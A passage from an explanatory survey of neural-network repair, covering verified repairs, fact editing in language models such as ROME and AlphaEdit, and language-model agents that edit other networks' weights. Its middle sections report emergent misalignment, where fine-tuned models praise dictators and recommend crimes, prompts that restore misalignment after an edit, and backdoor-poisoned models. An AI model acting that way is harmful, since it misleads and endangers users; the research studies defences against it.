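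The digit classifier's accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks because Fu and Li took the failing images from the same 10,000-image test set they used to measure accuracy. Correcting 100 of those images raises accuracy by one percentage point even if nothing else changes. The smaller repairs fit this explanation, since correcting 10, 20 and 50 images raised accuracy by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 points. REASSURE apparently caused almost no new errors but also corrected hardly any test images beyond those it was given, probably because the linear regions it repairs are so small that they seldom contain a second test image.

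The patches also make the network larger. In the collision-avoidance network, each region needed 66 new weights on average, or about 5,700 for all 87 regions, while the original network had about 3,000 weights. Provable repair adds a second copy of the network, which doubles its size regardless of how many regions are repaired.

### How the methods compare

The published results are hard to compare because each team chose its own networks and measures. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests 16 methods under the same conditions. It divides them into methods that retrain the whole model, repair a layer or adjust selected neurons. Arachne and NeuRecover belong to the last group, and the study classes REASSURE as a layer method.

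Retraining corrected the most given failures and raised overall accuracy the most. The neuron methods corrected more failures than the layer methods but raised accuracy less, which suggests they broke more answers that had been right. All the methods worked less well on more complex models. No method made the best repairs and raised accuracy while also preserving fairness, resistance to small disturbances and the old model's correct answers.

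The study provides less evidence about provable repair because it included only two layer-level methods, neither of which was Sotoudeh and Thakur's or APRNN. You et al. found 36 methods in the literature but dropped 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. They also cite interviews in which practitioners said industry doesn't use these methods because it fears side effects and lacks confidence in the published tests, some of which use test data for the repair itself.

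*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* gives an example of the second problem. As mentioned in the first section, some of the Fujitsu engineers' repairs to the car-image classifier broke no right answers. These repairs corrected very few images, sometimes only one or none. With some settings, the search left the weights almost unchanged, which is the easiest way to avoid breaking anything.

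The engineers used a simplified NeuRecover because nobody had saved the training history. On images showing the front or back of a car, the tool could correct some failures without breaking any right answers. On images of partly hidden cars, it avoided a drop in overall accuracy but still broke individual cases, probably because cars can be hidden in so many ways. When the engineers raised the number of images checked during the search that the network already got right from 500 to 1,000, the repairs broke more cases. They suspect this was because each broken image then counted for less in the score.

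### What a guarantee covers

A proof that a repaired network meets its specification applies only to the inputs in the specification. The exclusive-or network has at least three repairs that give the right answer for all four inputs. One, described above, uses ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Another, from the section on cutting out parts, uses ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). The third is the provable repair with two copies. The table compares them with the intact network on inputs that include two outside the specification.

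| Input | Intact network | x1 + x2 version | x1 − x2 version | Two copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The x1 + x2 version matches the intact network for all non-negative inputs but changes the weights more than the x1 − x2 version does. Minimizing the weight change would therefore give the x1 − x2 version, which alters the answer for (0.5, 0.5). This matters only if the network will receive such inputs.

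In a more practical example, the specification required the collision-avoidance network to advise "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Fu and Li then checked the mirror-image rule, for aircraft approaching from the right, in the 79 linear regions where the original network obeyed it. Provable repair of 20 or 50 faulty regions broke the mirror-image rule in 8% of those 79, while REASSURE broke it in none. A repairer would have to think of the mirror-image rule before adding it to the specification.

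Such rules are possible because the network's inputs are distances and angles, so "near and approaching from the left" translates into a few inequalities. Nobody can write similar inequalities for the pixels of every photograph that shows a cat. Usman and colleagues give this lack of formal specifications for images as a reason why NNrepair does not guarantee better accuracy. For a learned defect in an image classifier, the specification is therefore usually a list of examples, and only tests on other images can show whether the repair works beyond that list. Editing language models poses a similar problem, because a repairer may specify a fact in one sentence while users ask about it in many ways.

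## Correcting facts and behaviours in a language model

An edit that changes a language model's answer about where the Space Needle is should work however the question is phrased, without changing the model's answers about other landmarks. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, the editing method mentioned in the section on localisation. ROME treats part of a transformer as a memory and rewrites one entry.

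### A layer that works like a memory

The neuron blocks of a transformer, also called feed-forward layers, have two main weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream at a token into a list of neuron activations, k. The second, W, turns these into a vector v = Wk, which the layer adds to the stream. Geva and colleagues suggested in 2021 that such a layer works like a memory, in which k is a *key* that identifies the subject and v is a *value* that contains the information stored about it. At the last token of "Space Needle", for example, the key represents the Space Needle and the value may include the fact that it is in Seattle.

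ROME computes a change Δ to W that gives the key k\* a new value v\* while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. If the columns of K are those other keys, the total squared change in their values is ‖ΔK‖². This total depends on the keys only through the matrix C = KKᵀ, which Meng and colleagues estimate from a sample of Wikipedia text.

Let r = v\* − Wk\* be the change that the edit must make to the output for k\*. If δi is row i of Δ, written as a column, the problem for each row is to

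minimise δiᵀCδi subject to δiᵀk\* = ri.

This has the same form as the problem behind Optimal Brain Surgeon, and a Lagrange multiplier solves it in the same way. The solution makes δi proportional to C⁻¹k\*, and the condition determines by how much. Putting the rows back together gives

Δ = r(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

All the rows are multiples of one vector, so Δ has rank one, and ROME stands for Rank-One Model Editing. The edit changes the output for any other key k by

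Δk = r × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

In the simplest case, W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so every key is its own value. Suppose we want the key (1, 0) to produce (0, 1) instead. Then r = (−1, 1), and the new matrix is [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The key (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with (1, 0), so it receives 0.6 of the change and now produces (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The key (0, 1) has no overlap with (1, 0) and keeps its value.

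The matrix C lets ROME protect common keys. If the sample contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times and the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each, C becomes [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]], and (0.6, 0.8) receives 0.09 of the change. But the output for the rarer key (0, 1), which was safe before, now changes a lot. The last column of the table shows an edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) completely.

| Key | Value before | ROME, C = identity | ROME, (0.6, 0.8) common | (0.6, 0.8) fully protected |
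| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) |

#### Choosing the key and the value

ROME finds k\* by running the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the activations at the name's last token. It finds v\* by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when the vector replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the search objective keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

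ROME finds v\* by gradient descent, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, also notes. Gradient descent changes only this vector, and the formula then changes the weights. Like MEND, ROME therefore falls between repair and retraining.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for all the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. When asked about similar subjects for which the old answer is correct, the model preferred that answer in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also worked on all the original prompts, but the model then preferred the correct answer for similar subjects in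 only 40.4% of cases. In a separate comparison, 15 volunteers found text from ROME-edited models more consistent with the new fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models fine-tuned with a limit on the weight changes.

### Many edits at once

ROME's successor, MEMIT, edits many facts together. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys, V₁ their new values and K₀ a sample of keys to preserve, MEMIT minimises the errors on both groups:

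‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

MEMIT no longer has to match the new values exactly, so it can balance them against the old ones. In the example with identity matrices, it would move the output for (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). MEMIT also spreads each edit over several consecutive layers so that no single layer has to change as much. With four layers, the first makes up a quarter of the difference between the current and desired activations, the second a third of what remains, the third half, and the last the rest.

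*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes the trade-off by allowing only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. It computes a projection matrix P such that PK₀ = 0 and replaces Δ with ΔP. Then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ for any Δ, so the preserved keys keep their values. The last column of the table above shows an edit of this kind, but without AlphaEdit's penalty on large changes. For later edits, AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the facts it has already edited.

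The protection has limits. In the two-dimensional example, two preserved keys that point in different directions would leave no direction free for an edit. Fang and colleagues use 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as K₀, and in practice hardly any direction is completely unused, so they treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. This makes the guarantee approximate, and it covers only keys that resemble the sample.

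The 2,000 edits were made in batches of 100. In the table, "new answer" is the share of edited prompts for which the model ranks the new answer above the old one, and "neighbours" is the share of similar subjects for which it still ranks the correct old answer higher.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, new answer | Llama 3 8B, neighbours | GPT-J, new answer | GPT-J, neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
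| No edits | 7.9% | 89.5% | 16.2% | 83.1% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% | 98.6% | 63.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% | 99.8% | 75.5% |

Both scores compare two probabilities, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score around 50% on each. ROME scored near 50% on both models, as did MEMIT on Llama 3. AlphaEdit did much better and kept the model's scores on six general language tests steady through 3,000 edits, but the neighbour score on Llama 3 still fell by more than 21 percentage points. The neighbours of an edited subject are probably the keys that most need protection, and a general sample from Wikipedia may not contain them.

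### Memories outside the weights

A repairer can also leave the weights unchanged and store the corrections separately. GRACE keeps a list of keys, each with a new value and a radius. When the activations at a chosen layer fall within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with that key's value. Otherwise, the model runs as before.

Which questions a GRACE edit affects depends on the radius. Suppose GRACE stores the key (1, 0), a paraphrase of the same question has the key (0.8, 0.6), and an unrelated question has the key (0.6, 0.8). Their distances from the stored key are 0.63 and 0.89. A radius of 0.5 misses the paraphrase, 0.7 covers only the paraphrase, and 0.9 also changes the answer to the unrelated question. In a real model, nobody knows in advance where the keys of the paraphrases lie.

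WISE copies one layer's value matrix and writes the edits to the copy. It uses the activations to send each input to either the original or the copy, much as a router chooses an expert. Both methods find the new values by gradient descent, so, like LoRA, they train a removable module.

### Tests that edits fail

#### Consequences of a changed fact

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France and stop listing it among the sights of Seattle. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences *ripple effects* in 2023. They found that the leading editing methods didn't change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

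ROME's formula helps to explain this. A question about the sights of Seattle uses the key for Seattle, and the edit is designed to change the values of other keys as little as possible. A method that better protects other facts will therefore also protect those that should change. Meng and colleagues report that ROME needs one edit for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and another for "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

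When an edited model does state consequences of a new fact, they may be made up. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the surgeon Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Both claims are plausible for a physician, but neither was part of the edit.

#### Realistic questions and long series of edits

Most tests of editing insert false statements to ensure that the model has not already learned them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead took ordinary quiz questions that a model had answered incorrectly, edited the right answers into the model and asked the questions again. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5% of the answers in Llama 2, although the same methods score around 96% in the usual tests.

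The usual tests are easier in several ways. They use the exact wording of the edit for the question. They also use *teacher forcing*, which means that the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens, whatever it predicted earlier, so an early mistake can't spoil the rest. The tests stop the model once the answer reaches the right length, and they give partial credit.

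Cutting answers off at the correct length made one of the largest differences to measured accuracy. With ROME and Llama 3, Yang and colleagues found that 95.4% of answers were right when cut off this way, but only 47.8% when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Some edited models kept repeating the answer, and others went on to contradict it. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one model gave the intended answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

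Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row. The table gives their results for Llama 3.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
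| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

ROME was the best method for a single edit but useless after 1,000 edits. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but corrected almost nothing, partly because adding ordinary instructions to the question moved many inputs away from their stored keys. Fine-tuning retained more of the corrections than any other method, but it ruined nearly all the unrelated answers.

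Later edits interfere with earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues applied MEMIT to five batches of 20 questions, the first batch's corrections weakened with each new batch, and later batches were less effective even when first applied. MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in one batch, though it still corrected fewer than 30% of the answers. An operator who receives corrections gradually would do better to save them and apply the full set to an unedited copy of the model each time.

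These results come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the study didn't include AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's high scores come from the older kind of test, so they don't show how often a user would see a correct answer.

#### Methods from 2026

Several newer methods deal with long series of edits. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose which layers to change for each fact, instead of always editing the same ones. It reports that earlier methods start to lose both new and old knowledge after about 5,000 of 20,000 edits to Llama 3. In Yang and colleagues' study, 1,000 edits ruined the models, but the tests and methods differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. *LOKI* (2026) restricts changes to unused directions, as AlphaEdit does, but stores no additional memory.

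*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) presents a method that aims to produce, after every edit, exactly the same model as applying all the edits so far in one batch, so that their order does not matter. This is plausible because MEMIT's solution depends on earlier keys only through sums of their products, which the repairer can update with each edit. But the method is limited by the objective it optimises, because an edit can satisfy that objective without changing related facts or making the model stop at the end of an answer.

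Editing several facts about one subject is still difficult. ROME computes the key from the subject's name, not the question, so all facts about the Space Needle share nearly the same key. A second edit can overwrite the value the first one stored. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests a method called RoSE on such cases by checking whether the edited model still follows instructions. On one 8-billion-weight model, RoSE's overall score was 67.3% after 20 edits and 59.2% after 40. It beat AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE up to 20 edits.

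Two other methods do not rely on weight formulas alone. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, argue that existing edits fit the wording of the target prompt too closely. Their method also trains the model to prefer good generated answers, which improves generalisation but is retraining. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, present a method that looks up relevant corrections, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer during generation. They report better results than earlier methods on three benchmarks. A plain-text list of corrections is also practical for facts that change often, because anyone can read and correct it.

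### Removing a behaviour from the weights

Some learned defects in language models are habits and not wrong facts, such as the reasoning loops in which some Qwen models get stuck. A habit has no single subject whose key one could edit. If it corresponds to a direction v in activation space, however, a repairer can stop a weight matrix W from writing along that direction by replacing it with

(I − vvᵀ)W,

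where v has length 1. If the old output was y = Wx, the new one is y − v(vᵀy), which is y without its component along v. For v = (1, 0), this sets the first row of W to zero. Other matrices can still write along v, so the repairer has to change every matrix that adds to the residual stream, including the embeddings. Projecting v out of the activations during each forward pass has much the same effect and is easier to undo.

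The cut also weakens any feature that overlaps with v. If a feature's direction has a cosine of c with v, its readout falls from 1 to 1 − c². In the triangle from the section on separable parts, c was −0.5, which gives the 0.75 found there. A cosine of 0.2 reduces the readout by only 4%.

#### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice has the same effect. A weight edit that removes the habit would help an owner who can't go back to the earlier model or wants to keep other things the new one learned.

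In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for a direction behind this behaviour by subtracting a model's average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned ones. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, mostly with cosines above 0.8. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted a model's activations in much the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. According to Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Soligo and colleagues also showed that such directions can suppress misaligned behaviour across models. If this held generally, a repairer could find the direction once and use it on every fine-tuned version of a model.

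Later work suggests that models fine-tuned on different data don't always share the same misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also included models fine-tuned on insecure code. In a model with 32 billion weights, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. The format of the training data seems to matter as much as the subject, since rewriting the medical advice as code produced a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

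The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%, even though the two directions have a cosine near zero and hardly overlap. Later layers don't respond linearly to their input, so a repairer can't rely on the cosine to predict the effect of removing a direction.

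The behaviour may also be less stable than these measurements imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that the apparent effect was largely due to differences in answer length. It found only limited evidence for a stable internal signature.

#### Borrowing heads from the original model

Haseeb and Tahir acted on attention heads instead of a direction. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they found the five heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction. Three of these heads were the same in all three copies. They then ran the original model alongside each copy and replaced the outputs of the copy's five heads with those from the original model.

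| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed at least as coherent as before, but a good deal of misalignment remained, especially in the medical version. The test was also small, with only nine questions and 16 answers to each. The method needs the original model, so it works like the spares described earlier. It may be better than a complete rollback because it keeps most of the fine-tuned model in use.

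#### Why a cut in the weights may not last

Nadaf tried to permanently remove misaligned behaviour from a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. The directions to target came from comparing the model's activations, before any harmful fine-tuning, on prompts that described the speaker as reckless and on prompts that described the speaker as careful. Projecting these directions out of a misaligned model's activations as it wrote removed 36% of the misaligned answers (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Projecting out random directions made almost no difference.

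Projecting the directions out during the harmful fine-tuning prevented the misalignment completely, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The directions had an average cosine of 0.565 with a direction associated with the model's normal role as an assistant. By the formula above, removing them could reduce that role's readout by about a third. Nadaf repeated the training experiment with the overlap removed, and the projection still prevented the misalignment.

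Three attempts to edit the weights after training failed. One subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that lay along the directions, but this was only 0.3% of the total change. In another, Nadaf projected the directions out of the weights and then added them to the activations with increasing strength. The edited model became misaligned at the same strength as the unedited one, though it should have required a greater strength if the edit had removed the tendency to become misaligned. About 97% of the newly measured directions also lay in the space that the edit was meant to clear.

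These failures don't rule out weight edits in general. All three attempts translated activation directions into weight changes in the same way, and Nadaf found that fine-tuning had mostly changed the weights along other directions. Nobody has tried removing those other directions after training. The three tests also compared the probabilities of prewritten answers rather than judging newly generated ones. Still, Nadaf found that a particular kind of prompt could bring the misalignment back in the edited model, so an operator who tests such a repair only with ordinary questions may wrongly conclude that it worked.

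## Language models that repair other networks' weights

In the methods described so far, people decided in advance what kind of change to make to a network, and a formula, solver or search program calculated the values. In *weight-space programming*, a general-purpose language model examines a network, decides what is wrong with it and writes the new weights. The language model may do calculations, and sometimes it may run the network a limited number of times, but it doesn't use gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues at MIT introduced the term in a blog post on 2 November 2026. The studies discussed here are posts and preprints from the same month, so other researchers have had little time to check them.

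### A car controller and a looping language model

In one experiment by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, repaired a network that steered a simulated car and had failed every attempt at its task. Astra changed 6,073 of the network's 171,664 weights, according to Nusrat and Nusrat's *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026). *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports that Astra made the changes in a single reply.

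The best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba language model that often repeats the same piece of reasoning until it reaches its length limit. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Astra could read and change the model's weights in Python and run 50 rounds of forward passes on practice problems. It found that the neuron blocks in layers 15 and 19 were writing along a direction connected with the loops, and weakened this signal by changing 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the total. Removing an unwanted direction is an established technique, but here Astra also had to find the direction. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20 hours.

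| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row accounts for most of the improvement in maths. Before the edit, only about 7% of the answers to MATH-500 were complete, so few could be right. Afterwards, 66.9% were complete and 48.1% were right. The model's accuracy on the problems it finished therefore did not improve, although the problems it could finish before the edit were probably easier.

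Takehi and colleagues also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The Russian article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from a single local problem that an edit could remove. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing can remove something that blocks an ability the model already has, but can't necessarily give it a new one.

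*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, collects several criticisms of the post. Pyke found that the gain for Qwen shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how a model picks each token. The MIT team used the same settings before and after the edit, so the comparison is fair, but an operator whose settings already prevent most loops would gain much less. Most of the experiments were also run only once.

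Honnibal objected to the claim that Astra reads weights "natively", because every experiment on a language model used Python and the one on Qwen also used forward passes. This matters because, as Ahmed warns in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a model can use trial and error to find an edit that raises a test score, without diagnosing the fault. Such an edit may still work, but it is weaker evidence that the model could diagnose a different fault.

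The Turing Institute's own experiments were mainly about reading and writing weights. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each identified the game that a small network played in 12 of 12 cases. Both models fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so they had been using the weights. On three new games that the researchers had designed, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the games worked. A person can see much the same layout in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

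Astra was also better at detecting a planted backdoor than at explaining it. In all 10 runs, it used the weights alone to pick out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training. It picked out one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10 runs. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so someone trying to repair the model would still not know what to remove.

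### Recognising a repair that cannot work

Before starting a repair, an agent (a language model that works through a task with tools) should find out whether the repair is possible. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tests this with five tasks that mix impossible edits with difficult but possible ones. The agent should refuse an edit if the model being edited never learned the required ability. In another 13 tasks, the agent has to make repairs, such as removing loops or sycophancy from a language model or correcting a failing controller.

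They calculate the score for a repair as

S = gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c).

The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved, and D is the loss on other tests. The last two factors each reduce the score by up to 10%, depending on how much of the allowed weight changes (u) and computation (c) the agent used. An agent that achieves 60% of the possible gain, causes a loss of 0.1 on other tests and uses half of both allowances scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.43.

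| Agent | Repair | Recognising impossible edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.404 | 0.492 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.381 | 0.500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.300 | 0.491 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 0.571 (nine tasks) | 0.260 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.187 | 0.181 |

The three Claude models did no better than random guessing at recognising impossible edits. The other two scored lower, but their scores are harder to interpret because the benchmark gives zero to any run that its monitoring software flags for possible rule-breaking. Nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs, so all the scores are lower bounds.

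GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt the four repair tasks that involve reasoning loops, which are the tasks most like the Qwen repair. The published averages imply that Opus 5.5 scored about 0.28 on those four, Sonnet about 0.10 and Haiku close to zero. GPT-6.1-sol's score of 0.571 covers only the other nine tasks, so the fair comparison is with Opus's score on those nine, about 0.46. Marasini and colleagues report that no agent came close to a gradient-fitted repair of a language model. Some of the tasks may be unsolvable under the agents' rules, because the known solutions to half of the benchmark's 42 tasks used information or methods that the agents didn't have.

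### Planting faults that have an exact inverse

An agent can score low because it misunderstood a fault or because it understood the fault but couldn't compute the repair. Li and colleagues could tell which had happened because they planted the faults in four vision models themselves and knew how to undo each one. Their agent was Claude Opus 5.5, working under the strict rules described in the first section. In every round but the first, they told it that there might be no fault, one or several.

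In 183 runs, the agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models, where a repair means recovering at least 80% of the lost performance. It edited none of the 21 sound models. Leaving sound models unedited is valuable because fine-tuning sound image classifiers on the small set of labelled images lowered their accuracy by 1.9 to 13 percentage points.

Some of the faults, such as flipping a kernel or exchanging two blocks, are their own inverse. If φ is such a fault and θ′ the faulty weights, the repair is

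Δ = φ(θ′) − θ′.

If a converter has reversed a row of weights from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1), the correction is Δ = (−2, 0, 2). Adding Δ to the reversed row restores the original. The agent only has to identify the type of fault and the affected weights.

Editing the first layer can also undo some changes to the images. Suppose the images arrive as negatives, so that a pixel of brightness z arrives as z′ = 1 − z. A neuron that should compute wz + b can then use the weight −w and the constant b + w, because −wz′ + b + w = wz + b. The network then works as before, without a change to the camera software.

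Shuffled channels were harder to repair because the agent had to estimate their order by comparing their statistics with those of the previous layer. Sometimes it recovered the exact order. In two runs on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image, it found the shuffled layer but could only switch off the affected branch, which restored less than a third of the lost performance.

Diagnosis was usually the hard part. The agent repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs where it correctly identified the type and place of the fault, and in none of the 13 where its diagnosis was wrong. Most of the nine failures after a correct diagnosis involved an inverse that the agent couldn't compute. For example, when the normalisation statistics of an object detector had been reset, the agent recognised the fault in all three runs but recovered only 59–72% of the loss.

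### How an agent knows what is normal

The agent's best source of evidence was often *batch normalisation*, a type of layer that rescales activations. During training, such a layer records the mean and variance of each of its channels. These records describe a healthy network and travel with the weights. Let v be the stored variance of channel c in layer ℓ, and v̂ the variance measured on images in use. Li and colleagues give a simple measure of how far the layer has changed:

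dℓ = median over c of |log(v̂ℓ,c / vℓ,c)|.

If three channels have stored variances of 1, 2 and 4 and measured variances of 1.1, 1.9 and 4.2, the absolute values of the three logarithms are about 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so their median, d, is about 0.05. If all the variances in the next layer are three times their stored values, d there is log 3 ≈ 1.10. Using the median prevents one unusual channel from causing a layer to be flagged. A fault usually disturbs later layers too, so the layer to inspect is the first one where d rises clearly above its earlier values.

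The formula doesn't detect every fault. For example, reversing the sign of a layer's weights reverses the sign of its mean output but leaves the variance unchanged. The agents found this fault by also comparing the means.

The Vision Transformer, an image classifier, doesn't use batch normalisation, so it has no such records. To test how much they matter, Li and colleagues gave the agent 12 faulty and three sound versions of this model, with and without activation statistics from a healthy copy. With the statistics, the agent repaired eight of the 12 faulty models and missed no faults. Without them, it repaired four and wrongly declared four other faulty models sound.

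Three scripts given the same statistics repaired none of the 12 faulty models. A simple detector built on the statistics flagged all 12, but also flagged one of the three sound models. A script with a record of normal activations can therefore detect most faults of this kind, but the agent was much better at working out the cause and reversing it.

The record also has to match the network. The object detector contained normalisation statistics, but they didn't describe its own activations. Replacing them with newly measured ones lowered an undamaged detector's accuracy from 0.38 to about 0.12. The agent repaired flipped kernels in every run on the classifiers and the segmentation model where they were the only fault, but in none of three runs on the detector. In two of the detector runs, it measured an accuracy within sampling error of the normal value on a few hundred images and declared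 the detector undamaged. Li and colleagues think the mismatched statistics explain these failures, though they didn't test this with an experiment like the one on the Vision Transformer.

#### A trace of normality in the weights

Some of the agents found a reference in the mathematics of training. One fault added a constant to the detector's score for "background", which made it overlook objects. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. If βk is the constant in the score for class k, its gradient is

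∂L/∂βk = pk − 1 for the correct class and pk for every other class.

If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second class is correct, the gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. They add up to zero, as they do for any probabilities, so a step of ordinary gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the constants. Weight decay can only move that sum towards zero. If the constants started near zero, their sum should still be near zero after training.

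In the faulty detector, the constants added up to 6.03. Two of the three agents noticed that the excess was all in the constant for "background" and subtracted it. The planted value was 6, so they repaired the fault almost exactly, without any labelled images. The argument doesn't work for training methods that scale each weight's gradient separately, such as the widely used Adam.

#### A fault hidden by another fault

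An agent that has repaired one fault may not look for a second. Li and colleagues planted shuffled channels together with one flipped kernel. The agents missed the flipped kernel in all nine runs on the Vision Transformer and all three on the segmentation model. The shuffled channels caused most of the loss, and after dealing with them, the agents attributed the remaining loss to noise or a difference in the images. Activation statistics from a healthy copy didn't help with the flipped kernel.

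The 123 models counted as repaired include a few that still have a fault. When a model had both negative images and a weight matrix with its axes in the wrong order, correcting only the images recovered 92–97% of the loss, which is above the 80% threshold for counting a model as repaired.

### When a script does as well

If the same faults keep occurring, an engineer could write a script to check for them. Li and colleagues wrote one after seeing the agents' solutions. It calculates d for every normalisation layer, tries a list of known reversals on the most suspicious layers, and keeps a reversal if it raises the score on two separate groups of labelled images. On 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 and the agent repaired 33. The script was fast and made no changes to the six sound models.

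The agent did better than the script when the faults weren't on the script's list. Li and colleagues devised five new types, such as kernels shifted by one position and pairs of classes exchanged in the last layer. The agent diagnosed and repaired all 15 models, typically with four forward calls, while the script repaired four of them. For the exchanged classes, the agent compared the main output with an auxiliary output that the model had used only in training.

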